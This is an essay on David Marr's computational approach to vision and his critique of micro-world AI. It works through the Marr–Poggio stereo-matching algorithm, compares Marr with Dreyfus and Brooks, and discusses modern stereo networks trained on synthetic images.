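Marr ended *Vision* with *In Defense of the Approach*, a conversation between himself and an imaginary critic, in which he returned to the example of flight. People first tried to fly by copying birds, building wings and flapping them, and failed. They succeeded once they understood how an airfoil produces lift. The theory of lift shows what a bird and a Boeing 747 have in common, and why a gnat, which stays up by "treading air", is different from both.

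Marr thought much of AI still mimicked behavior without explaining it. Weizenbaum had come to regard ELIZA this way, as a program that mimicked a small part of human behavior, and Marr saw no reason to disagree. More controversially, he made the same criticism of Newell and Simon's production systems.

A production system is a set of if-then rules that act on a small working memory. Newell and Simon used such systems to model how people solve puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. If the memory already contains D = 5, one rule might add D + D in the last column and record that T is 0 and that 1 carries over. The next column is then L + L + 1, so another rule could record that R is odd.

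Such a system can get stuck where people get stuck, but Marr thought this proved little. He wrote that the only recommendation for such mechanisms was "that they cannot do something we cannot do". He compared this to vision research, where some physiologists treated images as mixtures of waves. That idea reproduces several visual illusions but is nearly useless for working out what is in front of the viewer.

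Marr preferred to study what people do well and without effort, such as seeing, because he couldn't understand how they could be so reliable without a sound method. By contrast, people are bad at mental arithmetic. He was sure that they do *something* well when they attempt it, but "it is not arithmetic", and nobody knew what it was.

ELIZA can fairly be accused of mimicry, because it had no method for finding out what the user meant. The charge is less fair to Newell and Simon, who had compared their programs with people step by step. Marr held that psychological experiments bear most directly on the algorithmic level, and a production system is a hypothesis about that level. But Newell and Simon did not explain why a mind that had to solve certain problems would need to work this way, and without such an explanation it is hard to tell a real match from a coincidence.

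### Procedures, property lists and frames

SHRDLU represented the meaning of a phrase like "pick up" by a small program, and Winograd and others saw this as a new way to represent knowledge. Marr replied that it wasn't a representation. To him, a representation was a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with rules for applying the system. One should be able to ask what the system can and cannot describe, and whether it gives each thing only one description. Both questions have answers for ordinary numerals. Every whole number has exactly one numeral, if we don't allow extra zeros in front, while one third has no finite decimal.

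The same questions make no sense for "procedures", because programmers can write a procedure for anything a computer can do. Marr called procedures a mechanism that a programmer may use to build a representation. He said the same of property lists, which store facts as pairs such as *color: red*, and of Minsky's frames. A reader can't tell what a program for the Fourier transform does from its individual instructions, and needs comments to follow it. In Marr's view, the comments then represent what the program is doing.

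SHRDLU is evidence for Marr's criticism, because it could not answer whether a pyramid can support a pyramid. The answer was implicit in its procedures but not explicit anywhere. The criticism doesn't apply to everything in SHRDLU, since its store of simple facts about which block supports which has a definite scope.

Marr accepted the use of symbols. He defined a formal scheme as a set of symbols with rules for putting them together, and he thought human vision "goes symbolic almost immediately". On his account, the visual system turns the brightness of each point in an image into statements about edges, ends of lines and groups of marks. He objected that symbolic AI's programmers hadn't worked out what their symbols should make explicit, or why.

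### How independent are the levels?

Marr wrote that the levels are "coupled, but only loosely". His imaginary critic objected that a theory might be excellent but nearly impossible for neurons to carry out, while the brain used a cruder version. Marr agreed that this had probably happened already. Horn had found equations for recovering an object's shape from its shading, and a computer can solve them in simple cases. People are much worse at this, and they may rely on crude assumptions that are often false. Marr still thought Horn's work would help researchers find the cruder version people use.

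Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988), in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, separated two claims that Marr's readers had confused. The first, that the same algorithm can run on different machines, is true. The second, that researchers can discover the brain's algorithms without studying the brain, they thought was probably false, because there are too many possible ways to compute anything. Evolution can't start again from scratch, so the brain may use a method that no engineer would choose. That method must also be fast enough to save an animal from a predator. They added that neurobiology had strongly influenced Marr's own choice of problems, and they doubted that the brain has only one level of implementation. Someone studying how nerve cells communicate treats an electrical impulse as hardware, while someone studying the cell's chemistry treats it as the result of a computation.

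Marr's approach has a mixed record. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, counts locating sounds as a success for theory, but thinks theory worked there because the problem is easy. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain could find the direction by sending the signals along paths with different delays and detecting where they arrive together. Forty years later, physiologists reported such delay lines in the barn owl. Pillow argues that nobody has managed to state the computation for recognizing objects usefully in advance. Marr's own proposals became dead ends, and programs that learned from large sets of images overtook them. Neuroscientists have also made important discoveries that no theory predicted, such as grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. Máté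 Lengyel defended the levels in a companion article, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*.

These objections are strong against starting with the computational theory and looking at the brain later, but weaker against the claim that an explanation eventually needs such a theory. Someone who had found the owl's delay lines first would still have had to learn about arrival times to understand what the circuit was for.

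Accounts differ on how much Marr favored the top level. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, wrote that Marr emphasized it because others had neglected it, "not because it is the most important". But in his 1976 working paper, Marr called it both the most neglected level and the most important.

### What is vision for?

The top level is harder to work out for vision than for a cash register, because we already know what a cash register is for. Even with the cash register, a theorist has to look at how shops actually charge. If a supermarket sells three cans for the price of two, splitting the cans into two piles may change the total, so addition alone is no longer the right theory of the bill. For the visual system, we have to work out the purpose from what animals do and how they came to do it.

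Marr knew that the purpose of vision varies between animals. The housefly's eyes give it little more than a few signals for landing and for chasing other flies. For human vision he chose a much more general goal, describing the shapes of objects and where they are. A lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington influenced him. She described patients with damage to the left parietal lobe who often couldn't name an object or say what it was for, but could still perceive its shape, even from an unusual angle. This is good evidence that the brain can work out an object's shape separately from its name and use, but it doesn't show that perceiving shape is the main purpose of vision.

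Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, argued that a complete three-dimensional model of a room would leave the viewer with nearly the whole task still to do. Such a model wouldn't identify "something to swat a fly with", which may be a newspaper or a slipper. What an animal needs to see depends on its body and its way of life, and Edelman held that facts about the hardware should influence the computational theory, Marr's top level. He reported that no successful computer vision program of the time tried to reconstruct a scene before recognizing what was in it. An anonymous reviewer of a grant proposal complained that Edelman had included too much biology when he should have been working on "computational problems as defined by Marr".

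Like Marr, Edelman begins by asking what vision is for, but he objects to Marr's answer. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend Marr's top level on similar grounds in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, arguing that it connects a mechanism to the surroundings that determine what the mechanism has to compute. The goal then becomes a hypothesis that researchers revise as they learn more about the animal.

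### Learning and evolution

Poggio helped create the levels and later revised them. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalls that he and the biologist Werner Reichardt had first distinguished circuits, algorithms and behavior in their work on the fly. In the spring of 1976 Marr insisted on replacing behavior with computation. Poggio thought Marr was right, but he was surprised that *Vision* contained so little about how a brain comes to perform its computations. He therefore added learning and development as a level above the computational theory, and evolution as a level above that.

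His main reason was practical. Engineers who know how to make a machine learn to recognize objects can build one without knowing which algorithm it ends up using. But a theory of learning can also explain why a task is hard. Poggio estimated that one object can produce at least 100 million distinguishable images: 1,000 from shifting it in the visual field, times 1,000 from turning it in depth, times 10 from rotating it in the plane of the image, times 10 from changing its size. By comparison, people can distinguish at most about 1,000 kinds of dog. Most of the variety in images therefore comes from the viewpoint. A brain that had learned to discount the viewpoint might need only one example to recognize a new face, where it would otherwise need something like 100 million. Poggio suggested that the layers of the visual cortex exist to learn this. (In the same paper, he called deep learning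 networks "likely to be just a distraction".)

Poggio printed two objections from colleagues. Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr, pointed out that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it is another task to explain at all three levels, not a level above them. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was more than a particular learning algorithm. Poggio conceded that other arrangements might be more logical, and Nishihara's seems better. It separates how a system learned from what it now computes, and someone could know either without the other. Poggio agreed that building a machine that learns to see would not by itself satisfy a scientist, who would still want an explanation at every level.

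## When did Marr think a restricted world was worth studying?

Marr accepted restricted worlds in principle. His own best-known work was on patterns of random dots, which look even less like everyday life than blocks on a table. *In Defense of the Approach* distinguishes miniworlds (his word for micro-worlds) that are merely particular, like white blocks on a black background, from general ones, which isolate a module, a part of a larger ability that works largely on its own. Marr wrote that only the general kind had proved valuable so far, and that for a genuine module researchers can "prove theorems that show the modules will always work in the real world".

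### What the blocks left out

Marr thought the great virtue of AI was that it made people test their opinions by writing programs. A definition like Bertrand Russell's, in which the percept of an object is the set of all its possible appearances, doesn't help a programmer. But because a program has to run, researchers chose worlds where most complications appeared only in simple forms. In Marr's view, these programs solved none of the individual problems and "ran just well enough to get by with luck".

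Marr's *Vision* (1982) describes nine processes that can recover surfaces from images, including depth from two eyes, shape from shading, and shape from motion. Marr complained that studying blocks had explained none of them. Matte white blocks have no texture and don't move. Waltz's program started from line drawings, which also leave out the shading and the second eye's view. A program for blocks can therefore succeed without any of the methods people use to see the shape of a sofa or a tree.

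Printed numerals had caused similar trouble for researchers who hoped to recognize things by detecting features in the image, such as corners and gaps. Marr asked his readers to imagine a 5 gradually turning into a 6. A corner disappears and a gap narrows, but almost no single feature is necessary for any numeral. He thought the approach could make some progress if researchers fixed the lighting, the viewpoint and the set of objects. It failed otherwise, but this was hard to tell from the literature because people don't report negative results.

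Marr was too harsh if he meant that nothing of value came out of the blocks world, since Waltz's filter led to a general method for scheduling and similar problems. He allowed that constraints like Waltz's might be useful at a later stage of vision. He had a stronger case that the blocks world had taught researchers little about seeing.

### Random dots

People see depth partly because each eye has a slightly different view. A finger held in front of a distant wall seems to jump sideways when the viewer switches from one eye to the other. The difference between an object's positions in the two images is called its disparity, and the brain can use it to estimate depth.

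The brain might match the two eyes' views by recognizing objects first. It could find an oak tree in each view, then the trunk, then the lowest branch on the right, pairing smaller and smaller details. Marr says this top-down way of thinking was common in machine vision in the 1960s and early 1970s. If it was right, nobody could explain how people see depth with two eyes without also explaining how they recognize objects such as trees.

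Around 1960, Béla Julesz of Bell Laboratories found a way to test this with random-dot stereograms. A computer fills a grid with random black and white squares and makes a copy. In the copy, it shifts a central square region slightly to one side and fills the gap with new random squares. Each image alone looks like noise, but when people view one image with each eye, they see a square floating above the background.

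Julesz's demonstration proves that disparity alone can produce a sense of depth. It also suggests that recognition plays only a small part, because neither image contains anything to recognize. The stereogram was a good miniworld for Marr because people still see depth in it even though it leaves out nearly everything in an ordinary scene, so the process can't depend on what is missing. Nobody had a comparable reason to think that people have a separate process for interpreting matte white prisms.

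Another of Marr's examples was Hans Wallach and D. N. O'Connell's 1953 study of the shadows of turning objects. People instantly see a bent wire's three-dimensional shape from its moving shadow, but they can't do this with a solid object. Marr explained that each part of the wire's shadow always comes from the same piece of wire, whereas the outline of a solid object's shadow comes from different points on its surface as the object turns.

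These experiments show that a process *can* work alone, but the brain may not always run it that way. Marr expected a little top-down influence even with stereograms. He also argued for modules in general, because if every part of a system depended closely on every other part, improving one would require many simultaneous changes to the others, which neither an engineer nor evolution could easily make.

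### The matching problem

To measure disparity, we must know which dot in the left image corresponds to which dot in the right. If each eye sees four identical dots in a row, there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs, and only 4 are correct. Marr called the other 12 false targets. If we pair the dots in order, they appear side by side at about the same distance. If we pair them in reverse order, each dot still has exactly one partner, but the dots would appear in a line running away from the viewer. Nobody sees this arrangement, although it is consistent with the images.

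The missing information has to come from somewhere else. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, took it from two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and matter forms objects whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Together with the obvious requirement that black dots match only black dots, this gives two rules for matching:

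- **Uniqueness:** each item in an image has at most one disparity.
- **Continuity:** disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere.

The reverse pairing obeys uniqueness but breaks continuity, because the disparity jumps from each dot to the next. Poggio later stressed that rules like these need only general knowledge of the physical world, not of particular objects. He thought results based on such rules would be as permanent as results in physics.

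Marr also wanted to show that the rules are sufficient, meaning that a match that obeys them must be the correct one. He imagined a white surface with random black dots. If a tenth of the squares on the surface are black, a patch of 20 by 20 squares has about 40 dots. All 40 match at the correct disparity, but at a wrong one each dot has only a one-in-ten probability of matching by chance, so about 4 do. In general, if the density of dots is *v*, the density of matches is *v* at the correct disparity and *v*² at a wrong one. The correct disparity therefore produces more matches, as long as disparity changes slowly enough for the patches to be fairly large.

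The argument needs enough dots, and Marr put the minimum density at about 2 percent. It also fails on a completely black surface, where *v* and *v*² are both 1, so every disparity matches equally well. The same is true of a blank wall.

Marr's simplification, which he compared to "spraying the world with black paint spots", weakens his claim about theorems. He proved that the rules pick out the correct match on a surface with random dots. It is plausible that real surfaces are similar enough, but that is an empirical claim. Waltz's catalogue of corners also rested on geometry, so Marr's advantage lay in his assumptions rather than in having a proof. They fit far more of the world, since most surfaces are fairly smooth and few are the sides of matte white prisms.

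### The 1976 algorithm

Marr and Poggio built the two rules into a network with one cell for every possible match. A cell is on (1) if the network currently accepts its match and off (0) if it doesn't. At the start, every possible match is on, including the false targets. All the cells then update together, again and again, by this rule:

*C*ₜ₊₁(*x*, *y*, *d*) = σ [ Σ_S *C*ₜ − ε Σ_O *C*ₜ + *C*₀(*x*, *y*, *d*) ]

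- *C*ₜ(*x*, *y*, *d*) is the state, after *t* rounds, of the cell for a match at position (*x*, *y*) with disparity *d*.
- Σ_S *C*ₜ is the number of cells that are on in the neighborhood *S*, which contains nearby cells with the same disparity. These support the match, as continuity requires.
- Σ_O *C*ₜ is the number of cells that are on in the neighborhood *O*, which contains the rival matches that use the same point in the left or right image. These count against the match, as uniqueness requires.
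- ε is a number that sets how strongly rivals count.
- *C*₀(*x*, *y*, *d*) is the cell's state at the start.
- σ is a threshold function, which gives 1 if the total in the brackets is high enough and 0 otherwise.

In the published runs, *S* was five squares across, ε was 2 and the threshold was 3. A cell in a single row has fewer neighbors, so the following example lowers ε to 0.5 and the threshold to 2. Each cell gets support from up to three squares on either side and comes on if its total reaches the threshold.

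Each image is a row of 14 squares. The left image has eight dots, at positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 13. The surface is flat, and in the right image every dot is one square further along, at 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 14. The network isn't given the shift, so it tests shifts of 0, 1 and 2. The table lists each match by the position of its left dot.

| Shift | Matches on at the start | Their totals in round one | On after round one |
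|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 8, 11 | 0, 1, 1 | None |
| 1 (correct) | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 1 to 13 |
| 2 | 1, 7, 10 | 0, 1, 1 | None |

The correct match for the left dot at position 8 is the right dot at 9. Three other matches with the same shift, at 7, 10 and 11, support this one. There are also two competing matches, because the left dot at 8 could go with the right dot at 8, and the right dot at 9 could go with the left dot at 7. The total is 3 − 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 3, so the cell stays on.

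The false match between the left dot at 8 and the right dot at 8 also has two rivals, both correct matches, but only one supporter, at 11. Its total is 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 1, so its cell turns off.

The network also fills in the blank squares. There is no dot at position 5, so its cell for a shift of 1 is off at first. But four nearby cells with that shift are on and it has no rivals, so its total is 4. All five blank squares between the dots come on in this way, while no blank square reaches the threshold at either of the wrong shifts. Nothing changes in the second round, and the network has found a continuous surface.

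Real stereograms take longer. The network needed 14 rounds to solve Marr and Poggio's first example, which had seven possible disparities and showed a stepped shape like an upside-down wedding cake. In a later mathematical analysis with Günther Palm, they showed that the network settles down for a wide range of values of ε and the threshold.

Marr thought the work also showed what goes wrong when people skip the theory. Several earlier programs had let matches compete only if they lay in the same direction from the viewer. This assumes that a person never sees two surfaces in one direction, but someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the surface and the bottom. The correct rule is that each marking is on only one surface.

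### A better algorithm for the same theory

Three years later, in *A computational theory of human stereo vision* (1979), Marr and Poggio gave up this algorithm as an account of human vision. They had several reasons:

- Without moving their eyes, people can fuse two images only over a small range of disparities, about 6 to 18 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). The 1976 network made no use of eye movements.
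- Some people can still fuse a stereogram when one image is 15 percent larger than the other, or badly out of focus.
- Stereo blindness often affects only objects nearer than the point where the eyes are aimed, or only objects farther away. This suggests two or three broad groups of detectors, whereas the network needed many finely tuned ones.

An experiment by Derek Fender and Julesz originally encouraged everyone, including Marr, to look for a cooperative algorithm, one in which neighboring matches support each other. Once people had fused two images, the experimenters could pull the images apart by about 2 degrees before the fusion broke. They then had to bring the images back to within 6 to 14 minutes of arc before people could fuse them again. A cooperative network would show this persistence. Marr later decided that a separate memory, which stores the depths after matching, was a likelier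 explanation. He also estimated that neurons would need at least 200 milliseconds for four rounds of the old algorithm, which seemed too slow, though he admitted that this argument wasn't compelling.

The new algorithm first blurs both images heavily, which leaves only a few edges and so few false targets. It matches these edges and uses the rough result to aim the eyes. Finer edges then fall within the small range where the algorithm can match them safely. It stores the depths as it goes. Eric Grimson's program for this algorithm mismatched fewer than 0.1 percent of the points on one stereogram.

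Both papers used the same two constraints. Marr's separation of the three levels was useful here because the evidence about eye movements and blurred images counted against one procedure but not against the theory of the task.

The theorem was less useful for settling whether the method would work outside the laboratory. The proof assumed that the items to be matched were already given, but with a photograph, a program must first find them. In 1979 Marr and Poggio wrote that nobody had shown that any of the cooperative algorithms, including their own, worked on natural images. Grimson (1984), in *Computational Experiments with a Feature Based Stereo Algorithm*, reports that he had to modify the newer algorithm too after trying it on natural images, especially aerial photographs.

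### Glass, lampposts and cactus needles

Since the theory states its assumptions, we can work out where it should fail. Marr and Poggio's own example is a goldfish in a bowl. Many points in the image receive light from both the glass and the fish, so they have no single depth. They argued that a program should match sharp changes in brightness, since each usually comes from either the fish, the bowl or a reflection. This helps when the edges are clear. Mahowald and Delbrück later built the 1976 algorithm into a silicon chip. In *Cooperative Stereo Matching Using Static and Dynamic Image Features*, they note that transparent surfaces still break the uniqueness rule when one image feature combines points from two surfaces.

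Shiny objects cause a different problem. A highlight on a kettle moves across the metal when the viewpoint changes, so even a perfect match gives the wrong depth. Marr noticed that a round lamppost causes a milder form of this problem, because its left and right edges are different lines on the post for each eye. Very thin objects break the continuity rule. A cactus needle may be only a pixel or two wide, so nearly every point on it is next to a jump in depth.

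None of this refutes the theory, but it does refute the word "always" in Marr's claim.

### Learning to see depth from artificial scenes

Modern stereo programs are neural networks that learn from examples. It is hard to measure the correct depth of every point in a real scene, so most of the examples are computer-generated images, whose depths are known exactly. These programs are a good test of Marr's distinction because they are trained mostly in a miniworld and then have to work outside it.

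In *FoundationStereo*, Wen, Trepte and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a network on a million synthetic image pairs and several older datasets, all synthetic except one of about 2,000 real pairs. They then tested it on four sets of real scenes that it had not seen in training. The table gives the percentage of pixels with a wrong disparity for this network and for an earlier one, Selective-IGEV, which had also trained only on other datasets.

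| Test set | Scenes | Size of error that counts | FoundationStereo | Selective-IGEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury | Indoor | Over 2 pixels | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| ETH3D | Indoor and outdoor | Over 1 pixel | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| KITTI 2012 | Driving | Over 3 pixels and 5% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| KITTI 2015 | Driving | Over 3 pixels and 5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The Middlebury figure is for half-size images and rises to 4.8 percent at full size. This is still impressive transfer from artificial scenes to real ones, achieved without proving a theorem.

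A Princeton study helps explain why such training works. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?*, Yan, Raistrick and Deng (2025) generated many versions of an artificial world, trained the same network on 5,000 image pairs from each, and compared the results on real scenes. When the rooms contained only sensibly placed furniture, the error on the Middlebury benchmark was 12.52 percent. It fell to 7.78 percent with up to 10 objects floating at random in each room, and to 6.60 percent with 10 to 30. The floating chairs and bushes are unrealistic, but they give the network many more shapes, edges and depths to learn from.

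Variety mattered more than quantity. A network trained on 500 pairs from the final version of this world had a lower average error on Middlebury than one trained on 100,000 pairs from an older dataset. The distance between the two cameras also had to vary. When all the floating objects were chairs, the network did better indoors, with an error of 5.29 percent on Middlebury, but worse on the road, where its error on KITTI 2015 rose from 5.11 to 7.02 percent. Yan and colleagues chose their settings by looking at these same test scores, so the scores are somewhat inflated. But a network trained on the final dataset also did well on two sets of scenes they had not used for tuning.

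These results support Marr's advice about choosing a miniworld. The relation between depth and disparity is exactly right in a room full of floating chairs, even though such a room is unrealistic, as a random-dot stereogram is. The networks also have some of the theory built in. For each point in the left image, FoundationStereo compares the candidate points along the same row of the right image, one for each possible disparity, and it ends with one disparity per pixel. Marr and Poggio used the same grid of possible matches in 1976, but they chose among the matches with two rules and a threshold, whereas the network learns from examples how to choose.

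Other results fit Marr's view less well. Realism helped too, since removing the furniture and leaving only the floating objects raised the Middlebury error from 6.60 to 8.35 percent. More awkwardly for Marr, FoundationStereo supplements stereo matching with part of another network, which estimates depth from a single image and learned to do so from real photographs. Julesz showed that stereo can work without help from the rest of vision, but this addition helps in places where matching alone can't give an answer, such as the dark hole of a guitar. Wen and colleagues credit it for their network's lead over others trained on the same small dataset, with an error of 5.5 percent against 7.5 for the next best. *Boosting Zero-shot Stereo Matching using Large-scale Mixed Images Sources* (2025) describes another network that combines the two abilities, partly by turning single photographs into artificial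 stereo pairs.

Variety can therefore replace a theorem for building a program that works on most scenes, but it is less useful than a theorem for predicting where the program will fail. Yan and colleagues found their network's worst objects and materials by training it and measuring its mistakes, though a reader of the 1976 paper could have guessed most of them. The worst objects included cacti, sea urchins and racks with tiny holes. Eight of the ten worst materials were kinds of glass and metal, many of them completely transparent or completely reflective.

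They removed these items from the training data because the network could not learn them without getting worse at ordinary surfaces. Wen and colleagues replaced any synthetic scene in which their network got more than 60 percent of the pixels wrong. Both groups were making their artificial worlds fit the uniqueness and continuity rules more closely. More examples of difficult materials help somewhat. When every floating object was metal or glass, the error on a test set of shiny and transparent things fell from 10.60 to 9.80 percent, but the error on Middlebury rose from 6.60 to 8.37 percent. FoundationStereo, a much larger network, reduced the error on shiny and transparent things to 4.16 percent, and its developers expect more transparent objects in the training data to make it more robust.

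## Where do the two objections agree, and where do they conflict?

Dreyfus and Marr attacked the same piece of reasoning, which AI researchers rarely spelled out:

1. A program succeeds in a small domain.
2. The domain is a piece of the world.
3. The program therefore has a piece of the general understanding that people have.

Rodney Brooks (1991), a roboticist at MIT, gives an example of this in *Intelligence Without Reason*. A 1963 program by Lawrence Roberts turned pictures of blocks into clean line drawings, but Roberts had painted the blocks well, controlled the lighting and chosen the background with care. Other researchers concluded that finding lines was a solved problem, and Evans cited Roberts to explain where his program for IQ-test puzzles could get its figures. Around 1970 an MIT robot looked at a stack of blocks and built a copy of it, which made it seem easy to connect Winograd's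 simulated blocks to real ones. Yet Brooks wrote in 1991 that no line finder could get such clean results from a natural image.

Dreyfus rejected step 2. He and his brother Stuart argued again in 1988, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, that a set of facts about blocks is not a piece of the everyday world.

Marr could accept step 2, since light and geometry are the same on a table of blocks as anywhere else. He objected to the inference from step 2 to step 3, because a program may succeed on blocks by a method that works only on blocks.

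### Two conditions

Dreyfus's and Marr's arguments each imply a condition that a program should meet before anyone draws broader conclusions from it, though neither man laid down a formal test. For Dreyfus, the program must find what is relevant for itself, in a situation that nobody has restricted in advance. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that in toy problems everyone knows what a reasonable generalization would be, whereas in real situations much of human intelligence consists in generalizing to suit the context.

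Marr requires that the domain isolate a real module and that there be a reason why the method will work outside that domain. In 1977 he wrote that a result in AI consists of an isolated problem, a computational theory of it, an algorithm, and a demonstration that the algorithm works. A working program supplies the algorithm and the demonstration, but it may leave out the isolated problem and the theory.

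SHRDLU fails Dreyfus's condition because Winograd chose the facts it could consider, so it never had to work out which facts mattered. It also fails Marr's condition, because Winograd restricted the topic of conversation, and a topic is not a component of language in the way that stereo vision is a component of sight.

Marr thought there was a better division. In 1977 he had suspected that English grammar had no clean theory, but *In Defense of the Approach* calls syntax "almost a module", needing help from meaning only with a few simple types of question, such as which noun phrase a clause refers to. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" raises a similar question, and SHRDLU answered it by checking the table. Marr thought AI researchers had noticed such cases and wrongly concluded that syntax was not a module at all. He credited Mitchell Marcus, who had built a successful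 parser, with showing otherwise.

Random-dot stereo meets Marr's condition, at least for most surfaces. The dots isolate an ability people demonstrably have, and the rules of uniqueness and continuity explain why the method should also work on ordinary scenes. But random-dot stereo fails Dreyfus's condition as badly as SHRDLU does, because Marr and Poggio decided beforehand that only the positions and colors of the dots would count, and their network had no way to identify other relevant features.

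The verdicts differ partly because Marr's condition was meant to test whether a method for seeing depth would work elsewhere, while Dreyfus's was meant to test whether a system understood anything. Marr wrote that his theory of vision did not cover what objects are called or what they are for. The two men could therefore have agreed about stereo vision alone, but they would have disagreed about whether enough such results could add up to an understanding of the everyday world.

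### Modules or a whole

Marr expected language to be modular. He admitted that there were few hints of what its modules might be above the level of syntax, but said of modularity, "I'm sure it must be present". Dreyfus and Dreyfus, by contrast, suspected that the smallest unit worth analyzing might be "a whole organism geared into a whole cultural world".

The two objections conflict here, but Marr had acknowledged that his approach would be likely to fail on systems that are not modular, and gave protein folding as an example. If Dreyfus was right about common sense, it is not modular either.

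One of Marr's examples shows how hard the question is. He imagined a reader seeing two sentences: "The fly buzzed irritatingly on the windowpane. John picked up the newspaper." The reader infers that John means to kill the fly, and would be less sure if he had picked up the telephone. This inference requires thinking of a newspaper as light, flexible and flat. But the second sentence might have gone on "and sat down to read", so the reader must also be able to think of it as reading matter, and a newspaper has other properties too, such as burning and rustling.

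Marr concluded that since we rarely know in advance which aspect of an object will matter, the mind must produce several rough descriptions of it at once. He wrote that nobody yet knew which descriptions were needed or how best to produce them. Marr had thus reached the relevance problem through the study of perception. His proposal works only if a manageable set of descriptions covers most of what people do with newspapers, which besides reading them includes wrapping fish in them, kneeling on them and hiding behind them on trains. Marr gave no reason to think the set would be manageable, though he presented the whole idea as exploratory.

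### Descriptions or skills

Marr asked readers to accept that seeing is constructing a description. If one process finds an edge and another finds the color brown, then on his account the brain joins the two results by using the edge's rough position and orientation as an address. He contrasted this with color printing, where the inks overlap and can smudge past the outlines.

Dreyfus took his example from Heidegger. A carpenter who picks up a hammer exercises a skill without needing a mental representation of it or a stored set of facts about nails, boards, customers and the purpose of the job.

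These claims are easier to reconcile than they look. Marr's symbols stand for edges and surfaces, so a carpenter's brain could describe the hammer's surface without representing the skill of hammering. Dreyfus and Marr disagree about how much of what people do depends on such descriptions. Marr granted that some animals, such as the housefly, get by without them. He thought evolution had moved toward more objective descriptions, which need more time and a larger brain but make an animal more flexible.

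### Patience or alchemy

The two men gave similar accounts of AI's early record. Marr wrote that the field had learned mostly negative things, among them that the first twenty obvious ideas about intelligence were "too simple or wrong", but he thought someone had to try them. He believed that in subjects like story understanding, nobody knew enough to ask the right questions, and he warned that the researchers exploring these subjects would almost surely not find a useful question themselves.

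Dreyfus had compared the same explorers to alchemists. By 1988 he and his brother were calling symbolic AI a "degenerating research program", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a line of research that no longer leads to new discoveries. They didn't object to exploration itself, and wrote that neural networks, which symbolic AI researchers had pushed aside, might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They objected to the belief that every domain must have a theory, which had kept researchers confident whatever happened. Marr didn't fully share that belief, since he allowed for problems with no clean theory.

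### The best reply on each side

The replies that follow are reconstructions, based on what each man wrote against other opponents.

Dreyfus could have accepted the theory of stereo without giving up anything important. He and Stuart granted that abstract laws can describe the domain of physics, even if doing physics takes skills that nobody can formalize. Light and surfaces belong to that domain. He could still have objected to Marr's extrapolation from the theory. *In Defense of the Approach* estimates that researchers understood 20 to 25 percent of visual perception, and in it Marr says he is "ready to put [his] money" on the rest being similar. But Marr had deliberately begun with problems he thought were easier, so the solved ones are a poor sample of those that remain. He had given a similar warning in 1977, when he wrote that a neat theory of an early stage of vision may tell us nothing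 about later stages.

Marr's best reply would have been that holism once seemed just as plausible for vision, until Julesz's random-dot stereograms showed that people can see depth without recognizing any objects. Failure to find a module therefore doesn't prove that there isn't one. Marr answers "Yes, I'm afraid so" when his imaginary critic remarks that claims about language having no modules sound like the early days of vision.

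Marr's reply succeeds against the claim that all perception depends on the background, but one surprising result about depth perception is weak evidence about meaning. Dreyfus's reply seems stronger on meaning, because Marr could name modules for vision and syntax but none for knowing what a newspaper is good for. This does not show that no such modules exist.

### Brooks and the real world

Brooks, who had read both critics, endorsed only some of Dreyfus's views and rejected the idea that vision must deliver a complete three-dimensional model of the scene. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed a third approach, building complete robots and testing them in the real world from the start. He argued that "the world is its own best model", so a robot that sensed its surroundings often enough could do without a detailed internal model.

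Brooks's robots ran on layers of simple behaviors. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and a new layer could override an older one without anyone rewriting the older one. The bottom layer of his first robot, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle, which weakened with the square of the distance. If one wall is a meter to the left and another is two meters to the right, the pushes are 1 and ¼, so the robot moves right. A second layer made Allen wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. Another robot, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs, although no part of its program kept track of the whole body or even a whole leg.

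Herbert, the most ambitious of these robots, wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. The behaviors that found the can sent no message to the ones that moved the arm. The arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. So if a person handed Herbert a can, it would carry on as though it had found the can itself.

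Herbert worked in real offices, which are more open than any blocks world, and nobody had tidied the desks for it. But its builders had decided in advance that can-shaped objects mattered and almost nothing else did, so it meets only half of Dreyfus's condition. It does worse on Marr's, because Brooks admitted that he had no guarantee simple behaviors would combine into useful ones and relied on "expectations without hard proofs".

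He also acknowledged that both traditional AI and his own approach had only "vague hopes" of generalizing. Traditional AI, he wrote, showed sophisticated reasoning in impoverished domains, in the hope that it would carry over to complex ones. His own approach showed simple tasks in complex domains, in the hope of reaching sophisticated tasks. Moving into the real world therefore removed the doubtful inference from tidy settings to untidy ones, but still left a doubtful inference from simple tasks to hard ones.

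It is also unclear that the real world has to be physical. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are much cheaper.

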